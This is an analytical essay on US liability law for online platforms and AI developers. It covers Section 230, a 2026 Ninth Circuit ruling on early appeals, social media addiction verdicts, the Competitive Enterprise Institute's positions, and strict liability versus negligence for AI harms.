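The signatories called early dismissal a "core function" of Section 230. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Under S. 1993, a plaintiff could plausibly allege that generative AI had played some part, and the company might have to go through discovery to show that it hadn't. A platform often cannot tell whether a user wrote a post with the platform's own AI tool, because people copy and save text. Even an honest dispute about this could therefore take a long time to resolve.

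Companies protected by Section 230 still have to pay to get lawsuits dismissed, so the cost of losing that protection is the difference between an early dismissal and a full case. Based on the Engine figures that Inserra cites, a small company facing ten weak lawsuits a year would typically pay $150,000 to $400,000 for ten early dismissals. If each case instead went through discovery and trial at, say, $300,000, the total would be $3 million, which could ruin a start-up but would hardly affect Google.

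Inserra also cites a 2019 study by Masnick, who found that 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with a little under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which operate under a less protective copyright law. The comparison is suggestive at best, because music companies also have to pay for licences, and that alone could explain much of the gap.

The early dismissal argument is stronger for websites that host or moderate users' posts than for chatbot companies. Courts regularly dismiss claims over users' posts, so S. 1993 could have taken a valuable protection away from these websites. A chatbot company can't count on early dismissal while it remains unsettled whether Section 230 covers its output.

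### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit weakened this argument in *California v. Meta*. The case combines thousands of lawsuits alleging that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and failed to protect young users. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 blocked only some of the claims. Meta appealed immediately, and TikTok joined the appeal.

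In US federal courts, a company must normally wait until a case ends before it appeals. A few rulings can be appealed earlier because an appeals court could not effectively correct them later, such as a decision that forces someone to stand trial despite a legal right not to be tried. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services such a right.

The court disagreed. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, published on FindLaw, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". She reasoned that Congress knows how to protect people from a trial when it wants to. One antitrust statute, for instance, expressly includes a right not to bear the cost of discovery and trial, but Section 230 has no such wording. Meta pointed to Section 230's phrase "no cause of action may be brought", but she read it as preempting inconsistent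 state laws. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have decided the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Companies can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230, and those that succeed still avoid discovery. But under the ruling, a company whose request is denied usually has to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court can decide that Section 230 should have blocked the claim. The company can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but Meta had tried that with one group of claims and the judge refused.

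Several supporters of the 2023 letter were dismayed by the ruling. EFF complains that the panel did not discuss the Ninth Circuit's statement in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Masnick quotes the same case's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites", which the signatories had also quoted against S. 1993, and notes that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now go ahead. Judge Nguyen reasoned that the court had sometimes used the word "immunity" loosely and had never before decided whether companies could appeal early. This is a fair reading of the precedents, but a company that should have won at the start must still pay to defend the case.

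The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, sees a benefit in the same result. Without it, EPIC argues in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), companies could use appeals to delay handing over internal documents. By late August, Meta had asked the Supreme Court to take the case. State courts have their own rules on appeals. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed Meta to appeal early and then ruled against it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

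After the ruling, Section 230 guarantees companies in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, less protection than the signatories assumed in 2023, so S. 1993 would have taken less from them. They would still have lost the chance of a dismissal by the trial judge, which is the cheapest way to end a weak case. The ruling may affect AI companies more than most, since their Section 230 arguments are untested and trial judges are more likely to let such cases continue.

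## Why does CEI resist wider liability, and what would it mean for AI developers?

CEI does not appear to have published a position on how tort law should treat AI developers. Its case against wider liability comes mostly from what its staff wrote in 2026 about lawsuits in which plaintiffs blame the design of social media apps for their injuries. CEI made these arguments about Instagram and YouTube, but they matter for AI because state governments are now making similar claims against OpenAI.

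### Addictive design on trial

In early 2026 a Los Angeles court began hearing a test case for more than a thousand others. The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., said that social media had hooked her from the age of ten and had worsened her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snapchat settled shortly before jury selection, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants. Her lawyers argued that infinite scrolling, push notifications and recommendation algorithms were product defects.

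Jessica Melugin and Alex Reinauer criticised the suit in *Chasing Platforms Instead of Ambulances*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article they wrote for National Review. They called the design theory "an end run around Section 230" and asked whether the platforms' design or the posts K.G.M. saw there had made her ill. If it was the posts, they argued, Section 230 bars the suit. The challenge is fair, since a feed with no posts would not make anyone depressed, but the design and the posts could both be causes. A feed that shows a teenager five hundred dieting videos may harm her in a way that one video would not, and the platform's software decides how many she sees.

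They also argued that the science is weak. They cited a 2022 review in which 21 of 25 research summaries included a caveat that their data came from a single moment in time. Such data can't show what caused what, but they can't rule out harm either, and a jury has to decide what happened to one person rather than to teenagers in general. Still, weak general evidence should make an individual claim harder to prove, and CEI has reason to worry that a jury will overlook this when the plaintiff is sympathetic.

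Their other main argument was that these features are protected speech. They relied on a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, which compared a platform's presentation of posts to a newspaper's layout. They also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated some content moderation as editorial judgment. The newspaper comparison works better for a feed that follows a platform's own content standards than for a late-night notification. The *Moody* Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

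On March 25, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported $3 million in compensatory damages, and Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* reported that the total later reached $6 million. That amount is trivial for either company, but a thousand such verdicts would total $6 billion.

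In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *‘Tech Panic’ Wins in Court, at the Expense of Free Speech*, issued the same day, Melugin said parents already had the tools to manage their children's screen time and complained of "an already destructive plaintiff's bar". Reinauer said "speech is not a drug". CEI was one of many critics, and Bloomberg Government described an unusual alliance ranging from the Cato Institute to Fight for the Future, a progressive digital rights group.

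### Does the argument carry over to chatbots?

During the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Trial Sparks Reckoning for Product Design* (2026) warned that a loss for the platforms could also increase the legal risk for companies that sell AI products. CEI's Section 230 argument would protect those companies less than it protects Meta.

When Melugin and Reinauer ask whether design or content caused the harm, they assume that somebody other than the company supplied the content, as on Instagram. But if a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, the company that runs it may be responsible for the words as well as the design. The plaintiff could then get past Section 230 by suing over either one, unless courts accept Jess Miers's view that the user who writes the prompt is the real author.

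A chatbot company would therefore have to rely more on disputing causation and claiming free speech protection. Causation may be easier to investigate than it was for K.G.M., because there is usually a record of what the chatbot wrote and when, but it could still be hard to prove if the user was already ill. The free speech defence is also uncertain, because the judge in the Character.AI case doubted whether a chatbot's output is speech.

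### The New Mexico penalties

New Mexico has won two separate cases against Meta. In the child safety case, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act in March 2026, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and rejected its Section 230 defence, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the case.

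In the other case, which was about privacy, a different judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion for misleading people about its control of their data, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained information from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Reinauer responded to this penalty in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *New Mexico's infinite money glitch: Cashing in on the First Amendment* (2026).

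The privacy case is difficult for opponents of wider liability because it concerned Meta's own statements. Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that the state's lawyers cited an article in which Mark Zuckerberg assured users that they controlled how Facebook shared their information. Free-market groups often recommend relying on existing laws, including those against deceiving customers, instead of new regulation.

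The size of the penalty is easier to criticise. The jury found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty comes to a little under $600 per violation, or about $12,000 for every person in New Mexico. Meta's lawyers said that the penalty should be at most $3.4 billion and that the state had not proved the statements harmed anyone. A penalty far above the harm could make companies too cautious, including about what they tell the public. AI companies have reason to watch the appeal because they make many public claims about the safety of their products.

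### What would federal preemption displace?

CEI's own writing on AI is mostly about a threat other than liability. In *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, Melugin told Congress in April 2025 that the greatest danger to American leadership in AI was "government overreach". Her testimony was mostly about antitrust. She encouraged Congress to preempt the growing number of state AI rules, but added that this was "a whole other hearing".

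In its October comments to the White House, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) called preemption "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI. It counted about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in the states and argued that much of AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate.

Neither document mentions tort law, so it is unclear how much liability CEI wants Congress to displace. Tort law is mostly state law, but judges, rather than legislators, made most of it, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. A federal statute could override only the state laws written specifically for AI. Someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice could then still sue for negligence. A broader statute could block that lawsuit. CEI's references to state "regulations"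 and bills suggest the narrower version, but a company facing a large negligence claim would have a strong incentive to argue for the broader one.

Brad Carson warned senators against repeating the mistakes of Section 230, a warning that also covers preempting state law without replacing it with federal rules. The criticism applies to CEI's comments, in which it asks for a "uniform federal framework" without describing what the framework should require of AI developers. The criticism applies less if preemption leaves ordinary negligence law in place.

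### When liability stops a useful product

The economic case against full liability starts from the fact that a company rarely collects all the benefits of what it sells. CEI hasn't made this argument about AI, but the argument fits CEI's emphasis on medical breakthroughs and better education, which would help many people who never pay an AI company.

The figures below are invented and describe two AI products that are equally profitable and equally dangerous. "Expected harm" is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one in ten chance of losing 2,000 counts as 200.

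| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before liability | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit to others that the developer can't charge for | 150 | 50 |
| Expected harm to others | 200 | 200 |
| Overall effect on society | +50 | −50 |
| Developer's result if it pays for all the harm | −100 | −100 |

If the developer never pays for harm, it releases both products, and society loses 50 from Product B. If it pays for all the harm, it releases neither, which avoids the loss from Product B but also gives up a gain of 50 from Product A. Making the developer pay for only part of the harm doesn't help, because it will release both products if it pays for less than half and neither if it pays for more than half. The two products differ only in their benefit to others, which the developer has no financial reason to consider.

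The government could reward the wider benefits directly, for example with research grants, and still make developers pay for harm. But that would require officials to estimate those benefits, and CEI generally doubts that officials can predict where a technology will lead.

The example also leaves out that a developer could make the product safer. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and reduces the expected harm from 200 to 60. A developer that never pays for harm has no financial reason to add it, because its profit would fall from 100 to 90. But one that pays for all harm would add the safeguard, release the product and keep 30. Society would then gain 180 from Product A and 80 from Product B, so even Product B, which was not worth having before, becomes worthwhile. Judging liability only by the products it stops is therefore misleading.

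### Strict liability or negligence?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for some AI harms, argues that liability addresses the central problem with advanced AI: developers create risks for people who have no say in them, and do not pay for the harm themselves. An extreme case would be an AI system that helped terrorists build a biological weapon. Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place.

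In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends a version of negligence. He calls advance regulation of the most capable models "anemic" and says courts' ordinary tort rules will therefore largely govern how companies develop them for now. In a negligence case, a court weighs how foreseeable and serious a risk was against the burden of the precautions, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. A developer that refused to spend 10 to prevent 140 of expected harm would probably lose, but if it added the safeguard, it would owe nothing for the 60 of expected harm that remained.

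Both rules therefore encourage a developer to add a cheap, well-understood safeguard. They differ more when nobody knows how to make a product safe. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution may release both products in the table under negligence, including the one that leaves society worse off, but releases neither under strict liability.

A court could avoid this by finding that it was negligent to release Product B at all. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts that courts would usually go that far, because they tend to ask a narrow question about reasonable care. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will look at how the driver drove and is unlikely to ask whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a judge could easily ask whether an AI company ran a standard safety test, but would find it much harder to decide whether anyone should have built the model.

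Strict liability has its own gap, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $10 billion takes a one percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's expected liability is at most $100 million. LawAI proposes to close this gap with punitive damages. When an AI causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, a court would charge the company for the larger risk too, even without malice or recklessness. This would make developers consider disasters for which no one could collect damages afterwards. But juries would have to put a dollar value on the risk of events that have never happened, and a small change in the estimated probability could change the award by billions. CEI already objects to how juries handle causation in ordinary cases, so it would have strong grounds to object to this.

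### Opposing both regulation and lawsuits

CEI also objects to many rules that would apply before anyone is hurt. When the House passed the KIDS Act in 2026, Melugin criticised the bill's "onerous directives for product design", according to CEI. Reinauer has warned that "precautionary regulation" could threaten wearable AI. If neither government rules nor jury verdicts should police product design, it is unclear what would make a careless developer change course.

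The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since CEI can oppose particular regulations and new theories of liability while accepting older theories. It hasn't called for abolishing negligence liability. But it also hasn't explained which lawsuits against AI developers it would accept, so other groups have given the fullest replies.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, replies that existing law is enough. In a study quoted by Reason, he lists negligence, product liability, failure to warn, breach of warranty and contract law, and says that judges adapt these rules as technology changes. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) that AI does not need special liability rules, and that such rules would discourage people from using AI and favour large firms over start-ups.

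This is the best available reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the campaign against design lawsuits. K.G.M. won on negligence, one of the remedies on Thierer's list. If judges are supposed to adapt old rules to new technology, applying them to an app's design is an obvious way to do it. The R Street Institute has itself published a much harsher account of tort law, which denies that governing AI through lawsuits is "adaptive common law evolution" and says that overzealous litigation could deprive the public of much of AI's benefit.

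Reason supported Thierer's preference for courts with two estimates. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of the tort system at $443 billion in 2020, while CEI put the cost of federal regulation at $1.927 trillion. The comparison doesn't show which is better value, because neither figure subtracts the benefits. The tort figure even counts compensation as a cost, although the injured person gains that money.

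The R Street Institute puts more faith in competition and informed customers. Damage to its reputation can punish a company whose chatbot keeps giving users bad advice, but this is a much weaker check when the victim isn't a customer or the harm is hard to trace. Contract law has the same limitation, since a person defamed by a chatbot may have no contract with the company that runs it.

Insurance might help, because an insurer can charge a careless firm more. But insurers are retreating from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist. The market for cyberattack insurance took about 20 years to mature. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason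 to buy cover against lawsuits.

### The cases and proposals of 2026

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) thinks the complaint could become a "playbook" for other plaintiffs and show legislators what to prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

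Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those that nearly all the states settled with Meta in August for $18 billion. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Most of the attorneys general who brought these suits are Republicans, so CEI cannot assume that conservative officials share its view of such lawsuits.

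In November, nonprofit groups sued several AI developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, alleging that they knowingly built technology that could be catastrophic for humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Ordinary negligence law is poorly suited to such a claim because it normally compensates people for injuries that have already happened.

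Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a bill that would end Section 230 and let people sue AI developers. It goes much further than S. 1993, which would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue. In its 2025 agenda, CEI urged members of Congress to oppose any repeal of Section 230, so it would presumably oppose the bill's repeal of that law.

The White House moved in the other direction with its legislative framework of March 2026, which would limit developers' liability when third parties misuse their models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, had suggested a similar protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but only for developers that obtain a safety certificate from a private body overseen by the government. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that innovative technologies have often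 developed with limited exposure to tort lawsuits. Certification would give the public something in return for limiting developers' liability, but it would also bring back some of the advance oversight that CEI distrusts.

A shield against liability for misuse would help a developer if a criminal used its model to write fraudulent emails. It would help much less against a claim that ChatGPT itself gave a user harmful advice. Preempting state AI laws might not stop that claim either, since Texas is suing under consumer protection laws that apply to every business.
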